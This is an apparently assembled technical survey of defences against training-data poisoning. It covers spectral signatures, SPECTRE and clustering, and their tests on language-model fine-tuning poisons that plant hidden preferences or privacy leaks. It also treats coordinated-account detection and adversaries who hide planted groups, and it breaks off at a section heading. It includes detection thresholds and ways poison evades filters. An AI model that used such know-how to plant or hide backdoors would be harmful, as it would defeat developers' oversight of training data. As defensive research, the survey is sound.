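The last step is needed because k-means returns two clusters even when the data are clean. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the cluster's items. The new network mostly gave clean items their existing label, but it tended to classify stop signs with stickers as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divided the number of items that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation and can also help, since the items under a clean label usually split fairly evenly, although some split as unevenly as 70 to 30.

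With 10% of each label poisoned in a set of handwritten digits, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of items as poisoned or clean. The same clustering on raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly. The method was also tested on one text classifier, which sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The poisoned examples were positive reviews with a made-up signature added and the label changed to negative, and they made up 10% of the negative class. The method separated them perfectly, and the signature appeared in a list of the main words in the smaller cluster.

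Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because a classifier must learn to tell its classes apart but doesn't need to learn differences within a class. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the method still found the poison and did not split the class by digit. But language models learn to predict every next word, so their representations also vary with topic, style and format, and any of these could produce the two clusters.

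### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which poisoned items lie far from the rest:

1. Train the network on all the data and take each item's representation from a late layer.
2. Within each label, subtract the average representation.
3. Find the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most.
4. Score each item by the square of its position along that direction.
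5. Delete the highest-scoring items, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned items expected, and train again from scratch.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small shape. With 250 poisoned images in one class, the networks misclassified between 74% and 99.8% of test images that carried the trigger. In the worst case, the method missed 57 of the 250, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of test images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

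The method deletes many clean items. The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm deletes the same number from every class. With ten classes and an assumed limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 3,750 images to catch at most 250.

When Tran and colleagues ran the method directly on the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Training strengthens the signal because the trigger predicts the label so well. In one test, adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, a measure of spread in the widest direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. With the poison present, the second largest was 1,031. A developer who uses a model not trained on the poisoned data loses this amplification.

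### How far away must the group be?

Let ε be the group's share of the items and |Δ| the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Along the line that joins the two averages, clean items lie on average ε|Δ| from the overall average, and members lie (1 − ε)|Δ| from it on the other side. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the two shares gives the variance that the group adds in that direction:

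(1 − ε)(ε|Δ|)² + ε((1 − ε)|Δ|)² = ε(1 − ε)|Δ|²

For a small group, this is about ε|Δ|².

The added variance must stand out from sampling noise. Suppose the clean vectors have d numbers each and vary equally in every direction, which is called isotropic noise, with a standard deviation of 1. In a finite sample, some directions will vary more than others by chance. Random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers, predicts that the widest direction among n clean items will have a variance of about 1 + 2√(d/n). It also predicts that a group starts to show when its added variance exceeds √(d/n). As with the planted clique, half the noise is enough. Since ε = k/n, the group shows when

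|Δ| > (nd)^(1/4) / √k

For a group of 250 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the required distances are:

| Items searched together | Group's share | Variance the group must add | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one CIFAR-10 class) | 1 in 20 | 0.9 | about 4.3 |
| 1 million (one topic) | 1 in 4,000 | 0.064 | 16 |
| 1 billion (whole corpus) | 1 in 4 million | 0.002 | 90 |

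The billion-item search can detect a smaller increase in variance because a larger sample has less noise. But the group's share of the sample falls faster than the noise does, so the required distance grows as the fourth root of n.

The spectral method would be pointless if members of a poisoned group were shifted by 90 standard deviations, because measuring each vector's distance from the average would already expose them. Clean vectors of 4,096 numbers all lie about 64 standard deviations from their average, give or take less than 1, so a member shifted by 90 would lie about 110 away. The distance check would expose typical members at a shift of only about 24. Within a topic of a million items, it needs a shift of about 21, while the spectral method needs a shift of only 16.

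Once the group is past the threshold, its members quickly become identifiable. At a shift of 18, the direction the method finds has a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true one. But a typical member still lies about 11 standard deviations out along it, while the most extreme of a million clean items would lie at about 5, so nearly every member would stand out.

The same added variance determines whether k-means isolates a group. Cutting a normally distributed cloud in half reduces the squared distances by about 0.64 per item, while splitting off the group reduces them by ε|Δ|². K-means therefore halves the clean data unless ε|Δ|² is above 0.64. When 10% of the data is poisoned, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, a shift of 2.7 is enough. For 250 items in a million, the shift must be about 50, and for 250 in a billion, about 1,600.

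### Partition first

These figures suggest that a developer should sort a corpus into topics before searching it, but this only helps if the group stays together. Cutting the data into ten random shards leaves 25 group members in each and raises the required distance by a factor of 1.8. If the group is spread evenly over ten topics of a million items each, the distance needed within each topic rises from 16 to about 51.

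Labels divide a classifier's training data into useful groups, because the attacker has to give the poisoned items the label that the trigger should produce. Pretraining text has no such labels. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study began with ordinary text, so a topic classifier might scatter them across the corpus. Sorting by another property, such as how predictable the text is, would probably keep them together, but the developer would have to guess that property in advance.

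Using fewer dimensions helps for the same reason. If a developer could compress the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 100 without losing the group's direction, the distance needed within a topic would fall from 16 to about 6. The difficulty is finding 100 directions that include the right one.

### SPECTRE and uneven variation

Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, so a poisoned group produces the widest direction only if the variance along its shift exceeds the largest natural variance among clean items. If that largest variance is ten times the average, 250 items in a million need a shift of about 200, compared with 16 under isotropic noise. The theorem of Tran and colleagues allows for uneven variation and guarantees separation when |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ is a bound on the standard deviation in any direction. For 250 items in a million, that is a shift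 of 155σ. Their version for finite samples also needs a group of roughly d × log n members, ignoring constants. That is about 57,000 members in a topic of a million, far more than the few hundred poisoned images in their own experiments, so the method can work on groups too small for the guarantee to apply.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that poisoned images often differ from clean ones in a direction that has little natural variation, so a search for the widest direction misses them. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that clean items vary equally in every direction. The method has five steps after the first round of training:

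1. Centre the representations within a label and keep only the directions with the most variation, usually fewer than 100.
2. Estimate the average and the covariance (the variances and correlations) of the clean items, using a robust estimator that a small share of bad items cannot move far.
3. Whiten all the items with that estimate.
4. Score each item by its squared length, with extra weight on directions that still vary more than they should. The widest direction gets about 55 times the weight of an ordinary one.
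5. Delete the highest-scoring items, again 1.5 times the expected number, and retrain.

The second step needs the robust estimate. Whitening with the ordinary covariance also flattens the variance along the group's direction, because the group is part of the data. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the method removed none of them with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust estimate.

The table shows how often the backdoor worked in CIFAR-10 networks after each defence. In the three-part attack, each poisoned image contains one of three trigger pixels, and the attacker uses all three together at test time.

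| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| Three-part | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older methods made the backdoor stronger because they deleted clean images and left the poison. Hayase and colleagues used a simplified form of clustering that deleted a random selection from the suspect cluster, so the clustering column may understate how well the original method works. Their results for spectral signatures with 250 poisoned images are also worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who used other classes and triggers, so that method's performance evidently depends a lot on the attack.

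SPECTRE's results depended heavily on how many directions it kept. With 20 directions, it missed every poisoned image in at least one test, and with 100 it removed as few as 4% of them. One attack needed at most 55 directions and another at least 85. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many numbers and keep the one that leaves the highest average score after whitening. The same procedure also identifies the label the attacker targeted, and did so correctly for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time.

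Sample size is a problem when extending SPECTRE to a corpus. The robust estimator's guarantee requires about d²/ε² items, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of directions and ε is the poisoned fraction. With 100 directions and 5% poison, that is 4 million items, though the method worked on about 5,000. With 100 directions and 250 poisoned items in a topic of a million, it is 160 billion. Hayase and colleagues tested the method with as few as about 16 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, or roughly 1 in 300. A group of 250 in a million is about 13 times rarer.

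### Finding the direction in one pass

A stream of a billion vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 16 terabytes at 4 bytes per number. A developer can find the widest direction without storing the vectors, by keeping a running total of the products of every pair of coordinates, along with a running average. The totals form a table with about 8.4 million distinct entries, which takes 67 megabytes at 8 bytes each. At the end of the pass, the table and the average give the covariance exactly (apart from rounding), and standard software then finds the widest direction. Keeping a separate table for each of 1,000 topics takes 67 gigabytes, which fits in a large server's memory.

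A cheaper option is Oja's rule, from 1982, which keeps only one vector of 4,096 numbers, or 16 kilobytes:

1. Start with a random vector of length 1.
2. When an item arrives, subtract the running average and compute the dot product of the item with the stored vector.
3. Add the item to the stored vector, multiplied by that dot product and by a small step size.
4. Rescale the stored vector to length 1.

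Items that vary along the widest direction produce the largest dot products, so the stored vector gradually turns toward that direction. It turns slowly if that direction is barely wider than the others, as it is for a group near the threshold, so the full table is safer for small groups.

Either way, the developer needs a second pass to score the items, because the direction is not known until the first pass ends. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring items during the first pass, using the current estimate of the direction, would tend to miss members of the group that arrived early. Computing the representations is a bigger burden than the memory or the second pass, because it means running a model over the whole corpus. To get the amplification that Tran and colleagues found, the developer must also train that model on the suspect data first.

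### Later tests on images and code

Attackers can design poison that the model represents much like clean data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral method flagged 135 images from a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case. The test favoured the defence by specifying which class was poisoned.

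SPECTRE has also had mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled data, small synthetic sets that stand in for larger ones. It separated the poison well on a set of house-number photographs but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third set never exceeded 50%. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* offers some theoretical support for SPECTRE. Its defense is for systems in which many clients contribute training data over time, and it trains a second model only on data from clients that a filter judges to be honest. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting with SPECTRE as the filter, this second model does not learn the backdoor.

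Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) is an attempt to tune the method. All the attacks in that study succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. That share is small for this field, but it is 40,000 times the share of 250 documents in a billion.

### Tests on language-model data

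Two studies from 2026 tested filters on fine-tuning data for language models. The first, *Phantom Transfer*, used a poison that gives a model a hidden preference for a chosen person, country or religion. The researchers tried 11 data-level defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on what remained and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion, depending on the target. The table gives the share of answers that named the target, averaged over four targets.

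| Defence | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Random tenth deleted (control) | 60% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 58% |
| Activation clustering | 50% |
| Language model judge that knew how the attack worked | 50% |
| Another model rewrote every answer | 33% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the same poison | 32% |

The three representation methods did little or no better than random deletion. The last two defences cut the average roughly in half, but neither reliably stopped the attack. The trained classifier eliminated the preference for one target and left it unchanged for another. Most of the figures come from single training runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

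These results provide little evidence about how well the methods find small poisoned groups, because the test datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. All three representation methods look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, and these datasets had no clean majority. The representations also came from a general-purpose sentence model that had not trained on the poison and so would not be expected to amplify it. The study is better evidence against filters that read examples one at a time. The judge that was told the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Against a cruder attack that inserted the same invented word in every poisoned example, a simpler judge and a comparison of word frequencies each caught all the poisoned examples, though the judge also flagged 6% of the clean ones. The researchers recommend adding audits of the trained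 model to data filters.

In the second study, the poisoned group was small. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. The poison made the finished model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. Furukawa and Oprea ran each of three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, setting it to flag 2% of the examples. They also had a language model judge each example's quality and safety.

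They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would score about 0.02.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector, responses only | 37% | 39% | 0.378 |
| Same detector, instructions and responses | 14% | 14% | 0.139 |
| Same detector, instructions only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Language model judge | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |

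Most of the other combinations detected no poison, and the judge was hardly better than chance. The best detector was about 19 times as precise as random flagging, but that result comes from a single dataset, and a developer would have to know in advance to run the detector on the responses. It also wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean examples, which would mean about 13 million false flags in a corpus of a billion examples.

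Even with the best detector, about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples would probably remain. Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 were enough to more than triple the clean rate of near-verbatim leaks in two of their eight combinations of model and dataset. The filter would therefore have to remove many more poisoned examples to prevent the attack.

All of these filters assess each example by its own text. The researchers also removed duplicate text before running the anomaly detectors, so the detectors could not use repetition within the group as evidence. They did not try activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE on the fine-tuned model's own representations, which would be the closest test of the original methods. With 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the isotropic formula gives a threshold of about 7 standard deviations. The developer could measure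 whether the poison is that far from the clean examples only after training on it.

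## How are coordinated accounts found in activity logs?

Activity logs provide evidence that a text corpus lacks, because they record what each account did and when. Most methods for finding coordinated accounts look for many accounts doing the same things at the same times more often than chance can explain. An account that uploads a few photos in an evening looks normal on its own, but a group of such accounts can show a pattern. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes 450 Facebook accounts that uploaded photos advertising diet pills and all switched among the same few internet addresses for a week. The paper plots their uploads beside those of 450 ordinary users, who uploaded at scattered times and from many more addresses.

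### A chance model for shared actions

A detector can reduce each log line to an account, an object and a time. The object may be a page the account liked, another account it followed, or the IP address or payment card it used. Cao and colleagues choose objects that are hard for an attacker to vary. An operator has a limited number of machines and addresses, and a customer who orders 10,000 followers by Friday fixes both the target and the deadline.

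Suppose a service has a million accounts and a million objects, and in one week each account acts on 50 objects picked at random. Two accounts then have on average 50 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.0025 objects in common, so about one pair in 400 shares an object. But a million accounts form 500 billion pairs, and more than a billion of those pairs share something. Several shared objects are much stronger evidence, especially if the two accounts acted on each of them within an hour of each other:

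| Objects in common | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs expected if the actions were also within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.2 billion | 15 million |
| 2 or more | 1.5 million | about 210 |
| 3 or more | about 1,150 | 0.002 |
| 4 or more | 0.6 | almost none |

In this model, a pair of accounts that matches three times within an hour is worth investigating, even though each account has taken only 50 ordinary actions.

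A model that treats all objects as equally popular underestimates how many objects unrelated accounts share. If q is the share of accounts that act on an object, the expected number of objects that two unrelated accounts have in common is the sum of q² over all objects. With a million objects, each acted on by 0.005% of accounts, that sum is 0.0025. Ten celebrities whom 30% of accounts follow would add 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, or 360 times as much. Following the same celebrity is therefore almost no evidence of coordination, although following the same obscure shop is some evidence. A detector has to give popular objects less weight, or most of the groups it finds will be ordinary fans.

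### CopyCatch

Facebook built CopyCatch to find accounts that inflate the number of Likes on its Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a group as suspicious if at least n accounts liked the same m Pages and, for each Page, all those Likes came within one short time window. It also allows for groups in which each account has to match only a set share of the Pages. Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but the paper gives an example with 20 accounts, 5 Pages and a window of one week.

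Each Page has its own time window, so if a group of accounts likes one Page in January and another in July, both sets of Likes count towards the same pattern. A method with a single window for the whole group would not count them together.

Finding every such group exactly is computationally hard, so CopyCatch searches outward from random starting points:

1. It picks a random Like and notes the Page and the time.
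2. It collects the accounts that liked that Page at about the same time.
3. It finds the m Pages that the most of these accounts liked close together in time.
4. It keeps the accounts that match enough of these Pages, adjusts the time windows to fit them, and repeats the last two steps.

This method avoids comparing accounts in pairs. Beutel and colleagues ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes using a cluster of more than 1,000 machines, and the running time only doubled when the data grew more than tenfold.

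The search can easily miss small groups because it starts from random points. Suppose 1,000 accounts each like the same 50 Pages, or 50,000 Likes in total. In the 3.3 billion Likes that the team used for many of its tests, one random start in 66,000 would land on one of them. With 5,000 starts, the largest number tested, a single run would have about a 7% chance of starting inside the group. Starting from legitimate Likes on the same Pages at the same time could also lead to the group, which improves the odds, and Facebook can run the search repeatedly.

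### SynchroTrap

CopyCatch assumes that an account can act on an object only once, which is true of Likes but not of logins or photo uploads. The system that Cao and colleagues built, SynchroTrap, allows repeated actions:

1. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a fixed time of each other, such as an hour.
2. For each pair of accounts, the system divides the number of matches by the number of distinct actions the two took. If each account took 50 actions and 40 match, the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67.
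3. It discards pairs below a threshold and links the rest.
4. It treats every set of accounts connected by links as a cluster.

The second step uses the same ratio that MinHash estimates for documents. For logins and photo uploads, the system also calculates the ratio separately for each IP address, because two accounts may cooperate from one address but behave differently elsewhere.

Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 1.8 × 10^17 pairs of users. SynchroTrap avoids most of these pairs by comparing only accounts that acted on the same object. Very popular objects are still a problem. More than 100,000 people a day logged in from some internet addresses, and each such address produces at least 5 billion pairs.

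SynchroTrap cuts the day into overlapping windows so that it doesn't have to compare every pair of accounts. If the matching time is one hour, each window lasts two hours and a new one starts every hour, so any two actions less than an hour apart fall together in at least one window. To avoid counting a match twice, the system ignores matches that lie entirely in the second half of a window. If 100,000 accounts each log in once, at times spread evenly over the day, each window contains about 8,300 logins and 35 million pairs. The 24 windows together contain about 830 million pairs, a sixth of the 5 billion pairs in the full day, and different machines can process the windows in parallel.

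The system stores daily match counts and adds them up over a week, so it doesn't have to reread old logs. On 200 machines, a daily job took a few hours and a weekly job took about 15 hours.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 large campaigns. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the accounts:

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Confirmed malicious in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
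| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

If the rates found in the samples hold for all the accounts, about 9,000 of the 2.2 million were innocent. Cao and colleagues don't give the size of the samples or describe a control group of unflagged accounts for the inspectors to judge. They also can't say how many malicious accounts the system missed. Facebook's other defences had caught only 253,000 of the same accounts, though, so the system clearly added something.

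Clustering accounts by similar activity can link accounts that have nothing in common, because an account joins a cluster by resembling just one member. Facebook's staff found that almost every account was malicious in clusters of more than 200, and they kept the method precise by discarding smaller clusters. An operator with 150 accounts would therefore go unreported, however closely the accounts acted together.

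Many of the accounts belonged to victims. Among those that installed malicious apps, attackers had hijacked 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners, and had created only 29% themselves. Facebook therefore gave large groups a challenge, such as a puzzle that a person can solve, instead of closing the accounts. It also reversed only actions that matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster, so that hijacked users would keep their own Likes. This let some attackers continue, and between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught twice, in some cases because someone had passed the challenge.

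### FRAUDAR and greedy peeling

Another approach treats the log as a network linking accounts to objects and looks for its densest part. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) scores a group of accounts and objects by dividing the total weight of the links inside it by the number of accounts and objects. The method ignores time.

Each link to an object with d links gets a weight of 1/log(d + 5), so links to popular objects count less. Following an account with 10 million followers counts about a sixth as much as following one with 10. A weight of 1/d would be too severe, because an object with a million links would then add no more to the score than an object with one.

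Trying every group is impossible, so the method peels the network:

1. Start with all accounts and objects.
2. Remove the one whose remaining links have the smallest total weight.
3. Calculate the score of what is left, and repeat until nothing remains.
4. Return the group that had the highest score along the way.

*Dupin* (2025) describes a parallel version for very large networks. In its small example, six members have links with a total weight of 14, for a score of 14/6, or 2.33. Removing two members leaves four whose links weigh 11, which gives the peak score of 11/4, or 2.75. Further removals lower the score to zero.

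Peeling always finds a group with at least half the best possible score, where a group's score is its total link weight per member. If the best score is g, each member of the best group must have links inside it that total at least g in weight, because removing a weaker member would raise the score. When peeling is about to remove its first member of the best group, the whole group is still present, so that member's links total at least g. Peeling always removes the member with the lowest total link weight, so every other remaining member's links also total at least g. Adding up these totals counts each link twice, once from each end, so the score at that point is at least g/2.

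The guarantee applies to the score, and a group with a high score is not necessarily fraudulent. If *a* accounts all link to the same *b* objects, the unweighted score is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is always below the smaller of *a* and *b*. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed 20 customers. Even if every account followed all 20, the score would be just under 20.

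The group that Hooi and colleagues found on Twitter is far denser. They ran the method on 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows from 2009, and it returned 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links present. That is about 11.8 million follows, for an unweighted score of about 1,400. The Weibo campaign could contain five times as many follows as this group and still score 70 times lower. A group of 250 accounts that all follow the same 50 customers scores only 42. To find such a group, a searcher would have to remove the denser groups one by one, including any that are innocent.

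To check the result, the team labelled 125 followers and 125 followed accounts from the group, mixed with 200 accounts from outside it, without knowing which accounts came from the group. They counted an account as suspicious if it behaved like a bot, linked to scams or had since been suspended or deleted.

| Accounts | Labelled suspicious |
|---|---|
| Followers in the detected group | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the detected group | 40% |
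| Outside accounts with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Random outside accounts | 12% |

Users delete accounts for many reasons, so the labels overstate fraud in every row. But 41% of the followers had posted advertisements for one of two services that sell followers, which is stronger evidence because almost nobody in the control groups had done so. The group was clearly real, but the labels show no sign of fraud for 43% of its followers, so this method's output is a much weaker basis for closing accounts than SynchroTrap's.

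Some of these uncertain members are in the group because of how the score works. Adding an account raises the score whenever its links into the group weigh more than the current average. Without weights, the group would include any user who followed more than about 1,400 of the 4,313 accounts, whatever the reason. Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017), in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes*, criticise this family of scores for including too many innocent accounts.

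### Dense blocks in a live stream

Peeling also works on records with more than two parts, such as account, product, day and star rating. The score becomes the number of events in a block divided by the total number of accounts, products, days and ratings it covers. With N parts, the sum in the proof counts each event N times, so the guarantee weakens from a half to 1/N of the best score.

D-Cube, which Kijung Shin and three colleagues published in 2017, finds such blocks in data stored on disk or spread over many machines, so the table doesn't have to fit in memory. But it has to start again when new events arrive. *DenseAlert*, published by the same four researchers that year, avoids this by storing the order in which peeling removed everything. A new event usually disturbs only a short stretch of that order, and the paper's algorithm, DenseStream, re-sorts only that stretch. Its updates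 were up to a million times faster than rerunning the fastest method that starts from scratch.

DenseAlert adds a time limit to DenseStream. It counts each event on arrival and subtracts it after a fixed period, such as a day, so it only needs to keep the most recent period's events in memory. This is consistent with the memory bounds for small dense groups, because DenseAlert stores every event in that period and looks for the densest block of any size.

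The time limit makes much smaller groups detectable. Shin and colleagues planted ten fake attacks in a set of 2.2 million Yelp reviews, ranging from three accounts reviewing the same three businesses to twelve accounts reviewing the same twelve. Nine of the ten densest blocks that DenseAlert reported were planted attacks, while four other methods, which ignored time or searched the whole period at once, found none. The reviews cover about 3,800 days and average fewer than 600 a day. The largest attack adds 144 reviews in one day, about a quarter of an average day's total but less than 0.01% of the full set. The test suited DenseAlert because the researchers packed each attack into one day and set the time limit to one day.

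Another test of the detector used 522,000 network connections with known attacks. The 15 densest blocks were all attacks. Across all connections, the detector ranked a random attack above a random normal connection 92.4% of the time. Three methods that needed the entire record scored between 92.1% and 92.6%, so using a one-minute window barely affected the ranking. But as the base-rate calculation showed, a detector that ranks attacks this well can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare.

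*Spade* (2022) applies the same idea to fraud at Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia. It updates the peeling order as transactions arrive, so a company may be able to detect a group after its first few transactions and block the rest. In tests, this could have prevented up to 88% of the fraudulent activity.

### Fans, protests and breaking news

The densest block that DenseAlert found in the Korean Wikipedia consisted of three users in an edit war, who edited two pages about regional prejudice 900 times in a day. Shin and colleagues reasonably count this as an anomaly, but a company looking for accounts with a common operator would call it a false alarm because the users were opponents.

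Breaking news can produce many such cases. Suppose five big stories appear in a week on the service with a million accounts, and 1% of accounts share each story within an hour of its release. If accounts share each story independently, about 5 pairs will share three or more of them, compared with the 0.002 pairs expected from random actions. But people with similar interests tend to share the same stories. If 2,000 keen readers share all five, they form about 2 million matching pairs and a cluster ten times the minimum size that Facebook used.

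SynchroTrap's similarity ratio keeps most of these readers from being flagged. If each took 50 actions that week and only the five shares match, a pair's similarity is 5/95, or about 5%. Accounts that a seller uses only for paid Likes would score close to 100%. So would genuine accounts with a single purpose, such as one a fan opened to like everything a singer posts, or one a protester opened for a particular cause. The ratio makes false alarms rarer, but those that remain fall mainly on the most committed genuine users.

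A better model of chance overlap would account for how popular each object was at that moment. If 10,000 accounts shared a story within an hour, that is weak evidence that any two of them are coordinated, even if almost nobody had shared it before. FRAUDAR's weight uses an object's total popularity, regardless of when the links appeared. DenseAlert's score has no popularity weight, so a sudden surge of genuine interest can look like an attack.

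Shared devices and internet connections can help identify coordinated accounts, because fans in different cities usually have their own. But a shared internet address isn't enough evidence by itself. Students protesting on one campus may share an address, and some of the addresses that SynchroTrap flagged belonged to public access points. A payment card shared by 40 accounts is much stronger evidence, since very few unrelated people share a card.

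### The distillation accounts in Anthropic's logs

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic applies similar reasoning to a language model service. It says that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The average is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce over a few months. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged more than 3,400. Even that might look like one company's software calling the model automatically. Anthropic relied instead on what the accounts had in common, and each of the signals it describes could also have an innocent cause:

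| Signal | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | One employer pays for many staff |
| Coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns | Customers run the same scheduled software |
| Many variations of one prompt | A popular template or app supplies the prompt |
| Heavy use of a few capabilities | The customers work in the same trade |

An account that shows all four signals is much harder to explain. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reports the first two signals together and suggests that the operator was spreading work across accounts to increase speed and avoid detection. The company also reports that MiniMax responded to Anthropic's release of a new model by redirecting nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

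Readers can't check the company's figures without the logs. The company publishes no error rates, thresholds or campaign dates, and it doesn't say how many legitimate accounts its detectors flagged. It also doesn't explain how it separated the laboratories' requests from those of other customers in the proxy networks, although the total of 16 million depends on that separation. It doesn't name the other companies whose reports supported some of its attributions.

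The press reaction did not fill these gaps. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune the next day, quotes no response from the three accused companies. The sceptics it describes mainly pointed to accusations that Anthropic had itself overreached in collecting data, for example by scraping Reddit. Those accusations do not bear on whether the accounts were linked.

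### Accounts that don't repeat themselves

An operator who once pasted the same comment a thousand times can now use a language model to give each account a different one, which defeats a search for repeated text. Rewording alone doesn't affect CopyCatch, SynchroTrap, FRAUDAR or DenseAlert, because they don't use the text. A network that has to promote a page by a deadline must still act on that page before then, from whatever machines the operator can afford.

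Methods for finding coordinated accounts in activity logs lose their advantage when the accounts have no common target. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated could support the same company on thousands of unrelated web pages over months, without any two accounts needing to post on the same page or in the same hour. A developer who later collects those pages usually sees the comments but not the login records, and so would have neither signal these methods use.

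A detector could group texts by meaning and count how many accounts make each claim or type of request, much as Anthropic counted variations of a prompt instead of exact copies. The count expected by chance must then include everyone who sincerely holds the same view or needs the same help, which is hard to estimate. If 1% of a million accounts genuinely hold an opinion, about 10,000 innocent accounts will express it, with a standard deviation of about 100 even if they decide independently. Another 250 coordinated accounts would be detectable only if the developer knew the 1% figure to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

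## What changes when an adversary, not chance, chooses where the group goes?

The limits on group size and memory given so far mostly assume random planting. A real operator chooses the group's members and what they share, and can study the ordinary traffic first. Theorists have worked out much of what this changes for the planted clique problem. They have studied adversaries with different kinds of control:

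| Model | Who picks the members | What the adversary may do to the links |
|---|---|---|
| Random planting | Chance | Nothing |
| Monotone adversary | Chance | Delete any links outside the group |
| Feige–Kilian | Chance | Delete links between group and background, and rewrite every link within the background |
| Feige and Grinberg | The adversary, after seeing all the links | Only add the links that complete the clique |

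The Feige–Kilian adversary can do everything the monotone adversary can. Feige and Grinberg's adversary can instead choose well-hidden members, but it can't alter the graph around them afterwards.

All of these have rough counterparts in account networks. An operator can limit its accounts' other activity, which amounts to deleting links between the group and the background. It can run decoy accounts, which changes the background. It can also hijack accounts that already blend in, as attackers did with most of the accounts that installed malicious apps in Facebook's data.

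### Deletions that look helpful

A monotone adversary can hide a clique from simple methods by deleting links outside it. These methods look for an excess of links, and the deletions can cancel that excess even though they leave the clique whole and make everything around it sparser.

Under random planting, the simple methods can find a clique of 200,000 items among a billion. The clique adds about 10 billion links to the total, 28 times the usual fluctuation. An adversary can bring the total back to normal by deleting 10 billion links elsewhere, or one in every 25 million links. Each member also has about 100,000 more links than an ordinary item, a difference of over six standard deviations. The adversary can remove this excess by deleting 100,000 of each member's 500 million links to items outside the clique.

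The spectral method is harder to defeat, but it has the same weakness. It finds the clique as the fastest-growing list of weights, which works only if the background behaves like noise. The adversary can choose two sets of 400,000 background items each and delete every link between them. Weights of +1 on one set and −1 on the other then grow by a factor of about 400,000, twice the clique's factor, so the method finds this decoy instead. The adversary has to delete 80 billion links, or one in 3 million, and the background has room for more than a thousand such decoys.

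Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues (2024) note in *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* that an adversary can break the simple methods completely by changing on the order of k² links, none of which touch the clique. Some spectral methods still work in related problems. *On the Robustness of Spectral Algorithms for Semirandom Stochastic Block Models* (2024) mentions one by Boppana that can split a network into communities even when an adversary adds links within communities and deletes links between them.

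### Why semidefinite programming survives

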